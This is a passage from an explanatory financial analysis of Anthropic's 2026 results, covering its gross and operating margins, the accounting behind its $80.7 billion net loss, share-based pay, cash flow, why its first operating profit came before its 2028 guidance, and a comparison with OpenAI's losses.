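| Compute for inference (assumed) | −$20 | −$20 |
| **Left before training and partners** | **$80** | **$80** |
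| Training and other compute (derived) | −$36 | −$28 |
| **Left after all compute** | **$44** | **$52** |
| Payments to partners (estimated) | −$7 | −$7 |
| **Left for salaries, sales and other costs** | **$37** | **$45** |

Training and other compute therefore account for the gap between 80 and 44 percent. By PitchBook's method, the final second-quarter margin was 52 percent, above the 40 to 50 percent that PitchBook thought Anthropic needed to justify its $965 billion valuation. However, the valuation also required enormous revenue growth.

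If a customer buys another $1 million of tokens and Anthropic has spare capacity, the company keeps roughly $730,000 after inference and an average payment to partners, because it does not have to train another model. The 52 percent margin is better for judging whether customers pay for all the computing Anthropic uses. Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to compute does not establish a gross margin, because compute expense includes more than the cost of serving customers. That is strictly correct, and PitchBook's figure is better understood as a margin after all compute.

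The cost of free users could also change the result. Suppose a company earns $100 and spends $30 serving paying customers and $20 serving free users. Its gross margin is 50 percent if it counts both costs, and 70 percent if it classifies the cost of free users as marketing. The Information reports that some AI startups, including Cursor, classify part of their inference costs as marketing, which raises their gross margin without changing their overall loss. It is unclear whether the 80 percent margin accounts for the cost of serving free Claude users. If it doesn't, some of the $28 in the table is inference for those users.

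In June, Smalera (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's S-1* that optimists and pessimists about the company disagree over the place of compute in gross margin. In September, Gruber (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that anyone who believed Anthropic was profitable was "as crazy as they are", and objected that the company relied on accounting methods it would not define or put in writing. His objection was reasonable for a margin that omits two of Anthropic's largest costs. For the operating profit, Anthropic's S-1 filing answered it within a month, along with Zitron's similar complaint.

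### Whether training is an investment

A factory owner who buys a $10 million machine and expects to use it for ten years records about $1 million of expense each year. People who see training as an investment think of a model the same way. The company pays to train it once and earns money from it afterward, so charging the whole cost to the quarter of the training run makes profit look too low in that quarter and too high in later ones.

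The argument is strongest for a company whose training budget grows quickly. In this invented example, each model earns twice its training cost in the following year, net of inference costs, and then customers stop using it.

| $ million | Earned from last year's model | Spent on training the next model | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Year 2 | 200 | 300 | −100 |
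| Year 3 | 600 | 900 | −300 |
| Year 4 | 1,800 | 900 | 900 |

The company loses more money in the third year than in the first, although every model it has sold has earned twice what the company spent on it. It becomes very profitable once it stops increasing its training budget. An investor who looked only at the first three years would think the business was getting worse.

The case against this view is that a model does not last as long as a machine. Anthropic earned most of its third-quarter revenue from models only a few months old. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months. If Anthropic stopped training, OpenAI and Google would continue, and many customers would leave for a better model. The invented company could skip training in the fourth year and make $1.8 billion, but it would have nothing to sell in the fifth. It has to train a new model every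 year to keep its existing customers and continue making $900 million a year, so training is in practice a running cost.

Some training also produces nothing to sell. Researchers run many experiments to learn how to build the next model, and some fail. US accounting rules generally require companies to record research and development as an expense when they do the work, partly because it is uncertain whether the work will pay off.

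The choice could change the reported profit considerably. *The Anatomy of the Anthropic IPO* warned before the public filing that profit would look artificially high if Anthropic recorded training runs as assets and spread their cost over several years. The table shows the effect on the second quarter, assuming that half of compute went to training in each quarter. Where the cost is spread, it is divided equally over consecutive quarters, starting with the one in which the money was spent.

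| Treatment of training costs | Charged to the second quarter ($ billion, derived) | Operating income ($ billion, derived) |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 2.78 | 0.97 |
| Spread over two quarters | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| Spread over four quarters | 1.74 | 2.01 |

Anthropic appears to have deducted training costs from its operating profit as it paid them, rather than using the more flattering method. Tully reports that its capital spending, the money it put into lasting assets, was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. That is too little to include much training, given total compute expense of $8.945 billion.

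That is the better treatment for a company that replaces its models within months. Spreading the cost over two quarters would be defensible, since a model is Anthropic's newest for roughly that long, but spreading it over several years would not. The investment argument is more useful for thinking about the future, because it draws attention to whether training costs will keep growing as fast as revenue.

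Anthropic has told investors that its training costs will not keep rising. Galileo Research cites leaked projections in which they peak at about $30 billion a year, compared with $121 billion for OpenAI in 2028. That peak would be 44 cents per dollar of revenue at four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or about $68 billion a year, and 20 cents if revenue reached $150 billion. But a company can stop raising its training budget only if its competitors do the same or if customers stop caring which model is best, and OpenAI's projection suggests that it plans to keep spending.

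## Operating profit, adjusted profit and the $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic deducts the cost of training its models when it calculates operating income, but it deducts a far larger charge only when it calculates net income. For the first half of 2026, the company reported revenue of $16.3 billion, an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, an operating loss of $693 million, a net loss of $80.7 billion and positive cash flow from operations of $3.93 billion. The profit, loss and cash flow figures differ because they include different costs.

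### From revenue to the net loss

Running the business cost Anthropic about $17 billion over the six months, and more than half of that was compute. Franzen also lists $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships and $3.15 billion for personnel, which leaves about $1.7 billion for everything else.

The table starts with revenue and subtracts costs to reach the net loss. The exact figures for net loss and adjusted profit come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026).

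| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 |
| Operating costs other than pay in shares and charitable charges (derived) | −14.67 |
| **Adjusted operating income** | **1.62** |
| Pay in shares | −2.20 |
| Non-cash charitable charges (derived) | −0.11 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.69** |
| Change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments (derived) | −72.39 |
| Other non-cash charges on financial instruments | −8.72 |
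| Other income, net of other expenses (derived) | +1.05 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.75** |

The $72.39 billion is the nine-month charge of $94.324 billion reported by Sacra, minus $21.936 billion for the third quarter. EconoTimes attributes the $72.39 billion to convertible notes, derivative liabilities (obligations whose size depends on something else, such as a share price) and SAFEs (in which an investor pays now for shares that the company will issue later). Many other accounts attribute all of it to convertible notes.

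The operating loss and this charge add up to $73.08 billion, about $7.7 billion less than the net loss. Franzen found the likely explanation for the difference in the cash flow statement, where Anthropic listed another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments.

That is about $1.05 billion more than the gap, so Anthropic must have had roughly that much net income from other sources, most likely interest. The company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after its May funding round, according to Tully, although more than half of that money arrived late in the six-month period. An average balance of $50 billion earning 4 percent a year would bring in $1 billion over six months.

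Franzen does not name the instruments behind the $8.72 billion. The equivalent gap in the third quarter was about $0.8 billion, so most of the first-half charge was probably a one-time cost, perhaps tied to the fundraising.

### Why a higher valuation produced a loss

Suppose a company worth $10 billion borrows $100 million from an investor, who can exchange the note for 1 percent of the company's shares. A year later the company is worth $25 billion, and the investor exchanges the note for shares worth $250 million.

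| Invented company, $ million | When it sells the note | After its value rises | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | 10,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| What it owes on the note | 100 | 250 | 0 |
| Loss recorded at this step | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Cash paid to the investor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect on shareholders' equity in the accounts | 0 | −150 | +100 |

The note is a debt until it converts, and this company records it at its current value. The debt's value has risen from $100 million to $250 million, so the company records a loss of $150 million, even though it has not paid anyone.

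When the note converts, the investor gives it up and receives shares worth $250 million. The debt disappears and shareholders' equity rises by the same amount. The company records no second loss and does not reverse the first one. Over the whole period, equity has risen by $100 million, the cash the investor originally paid.

If the company had instead sold the investor 1 percent of its shares for $100 million at the start, it would have the same cash and the investor would have the same stake, but the company would never have recorded a loss. Readers can therefore learn very little about the business from the charge, and it can even mislead them. If the company's value had fallen from $25 billion to $15 billion before conversion, the note would have lost $100 million in value and the company would have recorded a gain, probably in a bad year.

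Anthropic's net losses grew while its operating results improved. According to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street*, the company lost $8.3 billion in 2024 and almost $42 billion in 2025. Its operating loss shrank from $2.14 billion in the first half of 2025 to $693 million in the first half of 2026. Its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. Because the largest rise came in May, the second quarter, when Anthropic made its first operating profit, probably also included most of the $72.4 billion charge.

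OpenAI's accounts for 2025 have a similar gap. The company lost $60.4 billion overall, but only $20.92 billion of that came from running the business. Capefearadvisors attributes the gap to the same kind of revaluation, and says that the investor's gain is recorded as a charge to the issuer.

Amazon recorded about $50.5 billion of gains on its Anthropic stock in the second quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's rising valuation caused both Amazon's gain and Anthropic's charge, but the amounts should not match because the gain was on preferred stock and the charge was on notes and similar instruments.

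EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026) reports that an analyst at PitchBook, which studies private companies, also separated these charges from the costs of running the business.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November, after a share sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company does not revalue its own ordinary shares in its accounts, so once the notes have become shares, a rise in the share price will no longer add to Anthropic's net loss.

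### Pay in shares

The $2.2 billion of share-based pay is a different kind of non-cash charge, because Anthropic received work in return. Nolan puts its staff at 5,300 at the end of September, so the charge came to more than $400,000 per employee in six months. If personnel expenses included the whole charge, it made up about 70 percent of them.

Companies that leave this pay out of adjusted profit argue that it uses no cash and its size depends partly on their valuation. An investor who wants to know whether a company will run out of money can reasonably ignore it. But Warren Buffett and many analysts have long argued that it is a real cost to shareholders.

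For example, a company with 1,000 shares worth $10 each might owe its engineers $200. It can give them 20 new shares, or sell 20 new shares to an outsider for $200 and pay the engineers in cash.

| Invented company | Pays in shares | Sells shares and pays in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Shares afterward | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Original owners' stake | 98% | 98% |
| Value the engineers receive | $200 | $200 |
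| Reduction in operating income | $200 | $200 |
| Reduction in adjusted operating income | $0 | $200 |

The original owners are equally well off either way, but adjusted operating income is $200 higher if the company pays in shares. This is a good reason to prefer the standard measure for a company that pays its staff largely in shares.

Even the standard measure may understate the cost at Anthropic. Companies usually fix the expense of a share award at its value on the day they grant it. An employee who received $100,000 of shares in September 2025, when Anthropic was worth $183 billion, would have held about $527,000 worth at the May 2026 valuation, before allowing for new shares issued in between. The expense would still be $100,000, spread over the years the employee had to work to earn the shares.

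### The donation-matching charge

Adjusted operating income also excludes non-cash charges for Anthropic's program to match employees' donations to charity. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg described the program as a source of enormous wealth for nonprofits and a cost to shareholders.

Share-based pay accounts for nearly all of the $2.31 billion difference between adjusted and standard operating income in the first half, which leaves only about $0.1 billion for charitable charges. Those charges rose to about $2 billion in the third quarter.

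If Anthropic matches donations with new shares, as "non-cash" suggests, the match dilutes its shareholders just as share awards do. The case for leaving donations out of adjusted profit is still stronger than the case for leaving out share awards, because Anthropic could serve its customers without giving to charity but not without engineers. The case is weaker to the extent that people took jobs at Anthropic because of the match, since the donations would then be part of their pay.

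### The second quarter on each measure

According to Nolan, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin rose from minus 13 percent in the first quarter to 19 percent in the second. These rounded margins and the exact total for the half imply second-quarter adjusted operating income of between $2.21 billion and $2.25 billion. The table uses the midpoint.

| $ billion | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | First half |
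|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.29 |
| Adjusted operating income | −0.61 (derived) | 2.23 (derived) | 1.62 |
| Pay in shares and charitable charges (derived) | −1.06 | −1.25 | −2.31 |
| Operating income | −1.67 (derived) | 0.97 | −0.69 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 10% |
| Operating margin | −35% (derived) | 8% | −4% (derived) |

The second quarter was Anthropic's first profitable one on both the standard and adjusted measures. Nolan reports that adjusted margins were even lower in every quarter before the first quarter of 2026. Adjusted income is never lower than the standard figure when the only difference is that it excludes some costs.

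It is less clear which measure the $559 million forecast used. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, wrote of Anthropic's "first operating profit". Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) also called it an operating profit, without the word "adjusted". That word appeared in the investor documents that Fortune (2026) described in August, but AllMind noted that the public would not learn how Anthropic defined it until the S-1.

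PYMNTS reported that the forecast excluded pay in shares, which suggests it was a forecast of adjusted profit, but this is a single account of documents that Anthropic has not published. Anthropic beat the forecast by about $1.67 billion on the adjusted measure and by $415 million on the standard one.

If PYMNTS is right, the forecast was less impressive than the headlines implied. Share-based pay and charitable charges came to about $1.06 billion in the first quarter. Had Anthropic expected the same amount in the second, an adjusted profit of $559 million would have meant an operating loss of about $500 million on the standard measure. With the actual second-quarter charges, the loss would have been about $690 million. Anthropic may therefore have forecast an operating loss under standard accounting rules, but it made a profit on that measure because it did much better than it expected.

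### From the net loss to positive cash flow

Cash flow from operations is the money that came in from running the business minus the money spent running it. Accountants usually calculate it by starting with the net profit or loss, adding back charges that used no cash and adjusting for the timing of payments.

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Net loss | −80.75 |
| Change in the value of notes and similar instruments | +72.39 |
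| Other non-cash charges on financial instruments | +8.72 |
| Pay in shares | +2.20 |
| Non-cash charitable charges (derived) | +0.11 |
| Timing of payments and all other items (derived) | +1.26 |
| **Cash flow from operations** | **3.93** |
| Capital spending | −0.48 |
| **Free cash flow** | **3.45** |

Nolan writes that this was the first time Anthropic had reported positive cash flow from operations. In the first half of 2025, its operations used $1.5 billion in cash. The $1.26 billion in the table includes the benefit of collecting from customers sooner or paying suppliers later, which a company cannot repeat indefinitely. For example, paying a supplier's bill in July instead of June would have raised cash flow in the first half and lowered it in the second.

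Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending. Tully "did a double take" at Anthropic's $482 million in capital spending. The figure is low because Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity. Typically, a partner such as Microsoft pays for the chips and other equipment, which make up about 80 percent of a data center's cost.

Suppose a company needs $5 billion of equipment that will last five years, and could instead rent it for $1.2 billion a year.

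| Invented company, first year, $ billion | Buys | Rents |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 5.0 | 0 |
| Rent | 0 | 1.2 |
| Expense deducted from operating income | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Reduction in free cash flow | 5.0 | 1.2 |

In the first year, renting reduces operating income slightly more than buying does, but it leaves the company with $3.8 billion more free cash flow. Over five years, the company pays $6 billion in rent, $1 billion more than the equipment would have cost. Most of Anthropic's computing cost is already in operating cash flow, as payments to the companies that own the equipment, so its low capital spending does not mean that its computing is cheap.

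Tully reports that Anthropic has started buying chips for some data centers that other companies operate. If it buys more chips, capital spending will rise and free cash flow could turn negative even in a quarter with a large operating profit.

### The dispute over the word "profitable"

A profit mattered to Anthropic's share sale because investors had to decide whether the company could be worth as much as $2 trillion. Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches share offerings, told Fortune in August that coming close to an operating profit would make such a valuation "maybe not seem so crazy".

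After the S-1 resolved complaints about undisclosed accounting methods, the remaining disagreement was mostly about the first half of the year, when Anthropic made a profit by its own measure but a loss by the standard one.

Franzen wrote that the $1.62 billion adjusted figure "is not a profit under standard accounting rules". The Register attributed the same profit to Anthropic's "own adjusted accounting", in a passage collected in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). Both descriptions are fair. Anthropic warned of further losses and did not claim that it would stay profitable.

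Mowshowitz disagreed, writing that "Anthropic is profitable". His reasons were that cash flow was positive and that the notes behind the net loss were already "de facto converted", meaning that their holders were effectively shareholders.

He is right about the notes, but positive cash flow is weaker evidence. If Anthropic had paid its employees in cash instead of shares, its operations would have brought in about $1.7 billion, not $3.9 billion. Subtracting the $1.26 billion from timing and other items leaves about $0.5 billion. That is less than the roughly $1 billion of other income, which was probably interest on money from investors. By this estimate, selling Claude did not quite cover its costs over the six months, which is consistent with the operating loss.

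Mowshowitz's better point is that Anthropic has used little of its investors' money. He calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so since 2021 it had spent only about $10 billion more than it took in. Sacra puts the total raised lower, at about $125 billion, which would mean that Anthropic had more money than it had ever raised. The two probably count some of the financing differently, but on either count the company has used far less cash than its net losses suggest.

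Williams avoided the ambiguity by calling the second quarter Anthropic's "first-ever operating profit", which names both the measure and the period. He also found that the company had more cash at the end of June than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. Almost all of that cash came from selling shares and notes, so it is evidence of investors' confidence and Anthropic's ability to survive losses, not of profit.

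Anthropic was losing much less money than its main competitor, OpenAI, even before its first profitable quarter. The newsletter Augment Pulse cites a report that OpenAI had first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of about minus 122 percent, which implies an operating loss of roughly $7 billion. Anthropic's operating margin that quarter was minus 35 percent on somewhat lower revenue. Augment Pulse cautions that the companies may define their costs differently, but those differences would have to total about $5 billion to close the gap.

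## Why the profit came before the 2028 guidance

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic told investors that it expected to break even for the first time in 2028. It made its first operating profit about two years ahead of that forecast, a few months after telling investors that its costs would grow faster than its revenue.

### What Anthropic told investors in 2025

The Wall Street Journal made the guidance public in November 2025 in *Anthropic Is on Track to Turn a Profit Much Faster Than OpenAI*, which drew on financial documents from both companies. The figures were Anthropic's base case, and it also had more optimistic forecasts.

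"Break even" could refer to operating profit or to cash, and the Journal did not say which. But the forecasts it reported for the years before 2028 were for cash burn, the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the cash it takes in. Anthropic expected to burn about 70 percent of revenue in 2025, a third in 2026 and 9 percent in 2027. If burn kept falling, it would end in 2028, so "break even" probably meant that 2028 would be the first full year in which Anthropic did not burn cash.

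The Information reported the optimistic forecasts the same month, in *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow in 2028*. That cash flow would be well above break-even. In early 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* reported that the forecast date for positive cash flow had moved from 2027 to 2028. The 2027 date conflicts with the Journal's base case, so it presumably came from the optimistic forecasts.

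All these forecasts were for full years, so one profitable quarter does not contradict them. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so to finish the year with an operating profit, it would have to earn more in the fourth quarter than it did in the second.

The guidance was much further off on cash. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash from January to September, according to Sacra, in a year when the company had expected to burn a third of its revenue. That figure excludes capital spending, but this was less than half a billion dollars by June. The cash flow is therefore better evidence than the profitable quarter that Anthropic was ahead of its 2028 guidance.

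### The 2026 projections and the results

The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* breaks down the optimistic revenue forecast by year. *Anthropic projects $70B in revenue by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) adds a run-rate revenue target that Reuters had reported in October 2025.

| Measure | What Anthropic projected | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue | $4.2 billion (base case), $4.7 billion (optimistic) | Summer 2025 | $4.585 billion |
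| 2026 revenue | $15.2 billion (optimistic) | Summer 2025 | $33.2 billion by the end of September |
| 2026 revenue | Up to $18 billion | Early 2026 | $33.2 billion by the end of September |
| Run-rate revenue at the end of 2026 | $20 billion to $26 billion | By October 2025 | About $81 billion on 31 October |
| 2026 cash flow | Burn of about a third of revenue | Summer 2025 | Operations brought in $6.6 billion by the end of September |

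Bellan's account shows that Anthropic's 2026 target of as much as $26 billion was for run-rate, not the year's revenue. Fortune wrote that the company could "bring in" that amount in 2026.

Anthropic forecast its 2025 revenue well, but its forecast for 2026 was far too low. It passed its optimistic projection for the whole of 2026 before the end of June. The projection for 2027 was $38.9 billion, and at the third quarter's pace Anthropic would have reached that total around the end of October 2026, more than a year early.

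Amodei had given a wider range in an interview, putting the next year's revenue between $20 billion and $50 billion, according to TeamDay's summary, *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem*. He seems to have meant run-rate, since the same summary gives $8 billion to $10 billion for 2025. Anthropic's run-rate had passed $50 billion by July.

Costs were also far above plan. If Anthropic had brought in $15.2 billion of revenue in 2026 and burned cash equal to a third of that, it would have spent about $20 billion in the year. It spent $14.7 billion on operations in the first half alone, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges. This comparison is rough because it applies the base case's burn to the optimistic revenue figure, but it makes low spending an unlikely explanation for the early profit. Revenue exceeded the plan by even more than costs did.

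### Ordering compute before knowing the demand

Anthropic has to order computing capacity long before it knows how much customers will want. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving a data center takes a year or two. Anthropic was therefore deciding at the start of 2026 how much computing capacity it would have in 2027.

Amodei illustrated the danger with Anthropic's own growth. Its revenue run-rate was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said that a company that ordered $1 trillion a year of computing, expecting that growth, would go bankrupt even if its revenue reached $800 billion. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion, a quarter of the cost of the computing.

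Ordering too little is a smaller mistake. The company turns some customers away and may lose them to a competitor, but it survives. In its account of the interview, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei was spending more cautiously than the largest technology companies because even a slight miscalculation could sink Anthropic.

Amodei concluded from this that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated demand. The more common view is that a young company invests at a loss until it is large enough to make money. He called the 2028 date an attempt "to do the best we can with investors" and said that Anthropic could be profitable in 2026 if revenue grew quickly enough. He said this three months before the May forecast leaked, so he did not invent the explanation to fit the result.

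### One order and three levels of demand

Suppose a company orders $100 million of computing for next year and has to pay for all of it. It plans to use half for inference and half for training. Each dollar of inference supports $3 of revenue, the ratio Amodei used in his own example. The company also has $30 million of other costs.

| Invented company, $ million | Weak demand | Expected demand | Strong demand |
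|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 90 | 150 | 240 |
| Compute for inference | −30 | −50 | −80 |
| Compute left for training | −70 | −50 | −20 |
| Other costs | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| **Operating income** | **−40** | **20** | **110** |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | $1.11 | 67 cents | 42 cents |

The company spends $130 million in all three cases. With strong demand it makes $110 million, although it has not become any better at running its models. But it has only $20 million of computing left for training, so its next model will probably be weaker than planned. With weak demand it loses money but can train a much better model.

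Patel asked whether Amodei was predicting a profit because Anthropic was systematically buying too little compute. Amodei said no, and that demand was hard to predict. But he also said that Anthropic had bought enough for strong growth and not enough for another tenfold year. A company that orders less compute than it might need, because ordering too much could destroy it, should expect to run short fairly often. So a profit that comes from a shortage is partly a result of this caution as well as luck.

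Patel also objected to the assumption that half of compute goes to training. If AI is improving quickly, he argued, a company might rationally spend much more than half on the next model and accept a loss. Amodei answered that training has diminishing returns. Raising the share from 50 to 70 percent would make the training run only 1.4 times as large, and the company might gain more by spending the money on serving customers or hiring better engineers. This argument is reasonable if the company's rivals make the same calculation, but weaker if customers switch to whichever model is slightly better.

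### Signs of a shortage in the second quarter

Anthropic clearly had less computing capacity than it wanted in the spring of 2026, when it imposed the usage limits that Forrester described. Amodei explained in May that the company had planned for "10x growth per year", as VentureBeat reported, but had grown much faster.

A plan for tenfold growth is hard to reconcile with the figures Anthropic gave investors, which had revenue and run-rate roughly tripling in 2026, or with Amodei's statement in February that the company had not bought enough capacity for tenfold growth. Perhaps tenfold growth was the most optimistic case Anthropic studied. If it ordered capacity for something closer to the investor projections, it underestimated demand by even more than Amodei's remark about the tenfold plan implies.

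Anthropic's computing deals that spring are stronger evidence, because they cost money. InterCapital lists an April agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity (the electricity the data centers can draw) and another with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts. The Google and Broadcom agreement covers 2027 to 2031, so it could not help customers who were hitting limits in May.

SpaceX could supply computing capacity immediately because its data centers were already running. Willison (2026) quotes the description of the contract in SpaceX's share prospectus. SpaceX used the same two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, for its own AI models, and it began delivering capacity to Anthropic in the month they signed. Anthropic was renting from a competitor that could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. The full fee was $1.25 billion a month, more than the average of $1.13 billion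 a month that Anthropic had paid for all its computing in the first quarter.

A company with enough capacity would have had little reason to accept those terms. Anthropic signed more deals with SpaceX through October (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), so the shortage probably lasted well beyond the profitable quarter. Anthropic also says in its S-1 that it buys short-term compute "during periods of high demand" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

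Amodei's account fits Anthropic's move toward profit better than it fits the timing. In the invented example, capacity is fixed and demand is higher than the company expected. The first quarter of 2026 was close to that, with revenue up 132 percent and compute expense up only 15 percent, yet Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion. The profit came a quarter later, when compute expense rose by 64 percent. Anthropic's revenue had started so far below its costs that one quarter of unexpectedly high demand was not enough to make it profitable.

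The account also implies that strong demand leaves less compute for training, but estimates of training's share in the second quarter differ too much to confirm this.

### Better unit economics

A rival explanation is that Anthropic began to earn more from each unit of computing. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst at SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that compute costs roughly $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. Inference would then cost 20 to 30 cents per dollar of revenue, the same range as estimates based on Anthropic's reported margins. But Dylan Patel was describing a peak, and he mentioned models that Anthropic released at the end of the second quarter or later.

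Anthropic's old projections also support this explanation. According to The Decoder, the company expected its gross margin, measured after server costs, to rise from 50 percent in 2025 to 77 percent by 2028. The Financial Times reported a margin above 80 percent in September 2026. The two figures may count different costs, but Anthropic seems to have reached the margin and cash flow it projected for 2028 about two years early.

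The effects of a compute shortage are hard to separate from real efficiency, because a shortage keeps chips busy and so makes a company look efficient. Unlike savings from better software, the gains from busier chips disappear if the company later buys too much capacity. Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue probably fell too much at the start of 2026 for busier chips alone to explain it, so the profit probably required better unit economics.

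But they do not explain why the profit surprised Anthropic. The company had already planned for large improvements in its margin, and in early 2026 it still expected to burn cash for longer than it had previously expected. Its largest forecasting error was in revenue.

### Spending postponed for investors

The third explanation is that Anthropic held back spending to look profitable while it was raising money. It had a motive, since it closed a $65 billion funding round on 28 May. Four days later, it confidentially submitted a draft S-1 (Anthropic, 2026).

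Two facts support this explanation. On the adjusted measure, Anthropic spent about $1 billion less in the quarter than its May forecast implied. It also paid SpaceX less in May and June than it would from July, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported on the day of the forecast. But late delivery of capacity would also explain both facts, and SpaceX's filing attributes the reduced fee to a gradual start.

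The evidence against the idea that Anthropic held back spending is stronger. 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) puts adjusted operating income at $2.235 billion for the second quarter, which implies costs of $9.3 billion on that measure, up about 74 percent from about $5.3 billion in the first quarter. A company trying to hold back spending would not normally let it rise that fast, or sign an expensive new computing contract halfway through the quarter.

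Postponing costs would also have been a poor tactic. Investors in the May funding round saw a forecast, so they did not need Anthropic to produce the profit first. Buyers in the public share sale saw the third-quarter accounts before trading began in November, and moving a cost from June to July would have made those accounts worse. The tactic could have worked only if Anthropic had expected to sell its shares before those accounts were ready. That is possible, but no direct evidence supports it.

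Unexpected demand best explains why the profit came in 2026 rather than 2028, and cheaper inference helped Anthropic keep more of the extra revenue. The discount from SpaceX and other delayed costs may have turned a small loss into a small profit, but they cannot explain why revenue was running at more than twice the projection.

### Why OpenAI expects to wait until 2030

That same summer, OpenAI gave its investors a much later date for becoming profitable. It expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, roughly three-quarters of that year's revenue, and meaningful profits by 2030 (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). The Journal calculated that OpenAI would burn about 14 times as much cash as Anthropic before becoming profitable. OpenAI made these projections before it signed several of its largest computing contracts.

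OpenAI's losses in 2026 fit that plan. In the third quarter, its revenue grew almost 50 percent from the previous quarter, but its adjusted operating loss still rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to the Journal's figures as relayed in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
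| Revenue | 16.96 | 10.0 |
| Costs on the adjusted measure (derived) | 14.49 | 20.9 |
| **Adjusted operating income** | **2.46** | **−10.9** |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

Both companies' adjusted results exclude stock-based pay. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts OpenAI's at $2.6 billion for the quarter, and including it would raise the company's loss to at least $13.5 billion. The adjusted measures may differ in other ways, and the companies count sales through partners differently, but neither difference could explain a gap of more than $13 billion.

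About half of the gap comes from revenue and half from spending. Anthropic took in $7 billion more revenue than OpenAI and spent $6.4 billion less. Even with Anthropic's revenue, OpenAI would have lost nearly $4 billion.

The difference in revenue has a lot to do with who the customers are. Businesses supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and most of them pay for each token, so their bills rise when they give Claude longer jobs. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), and consumers supply about half of its revenue, or about $5 billion a quarter. That is at most about $17 a month for each paying user. When someone on a fixed monthly plan uses ChatGPT more, OpenAI's costs rise but the subscriber's payment does not.

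OpenAI also spends money serving people who use ChatGPT for free. It has shown them ads since February, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August the advertising business was on course to earn $1 billion a year. That is only about 2 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue. Anthropic has fewer free users. In its 2025 projections, counting them lowered that year's gross margin by just 3 percentage points.

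This difference is shrinking. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company's enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter and now brought in more than half of its revenue. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also attributed the faster growth partly to demand for OpenAI's enterprise products.

The difference in spending is largely deliberate. OpenAI has paid for image and video generation, which need much more computing than text and which Anthropic mostly avoided. It has also worked on a web browser, a consumer device and humanoid robots. According to the Journal, it set aside far more computing for research than Anthropic did, and planned to spend almost $100 billion on backup capacity in case demand exceeded its forecasts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the risk of too little computing power was "more significant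 and more likely than the risk of having too much".

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that the company could break even if it wanted to. A year later, it would have had to cut its adjusted costs by more than half to break even without raising revenue. Cuts that deep would have to include much of its research and probably some of the free service that brings in new customers.

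Amodei's rule that losses come from overestimated demand does not describe OpenAI well. OpenAI told investors years in advance that it would lose tens of billions of dollars, while forecasting enormous growth in sales. It chose to spend more on research and capacity than its customers could yet pay for, which Patel had argued could be rational. Anthropic could do the same with the money it has raised, and would then report losses even if it predicted demand perfectly.

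## The return to an operating loss in the third quarter

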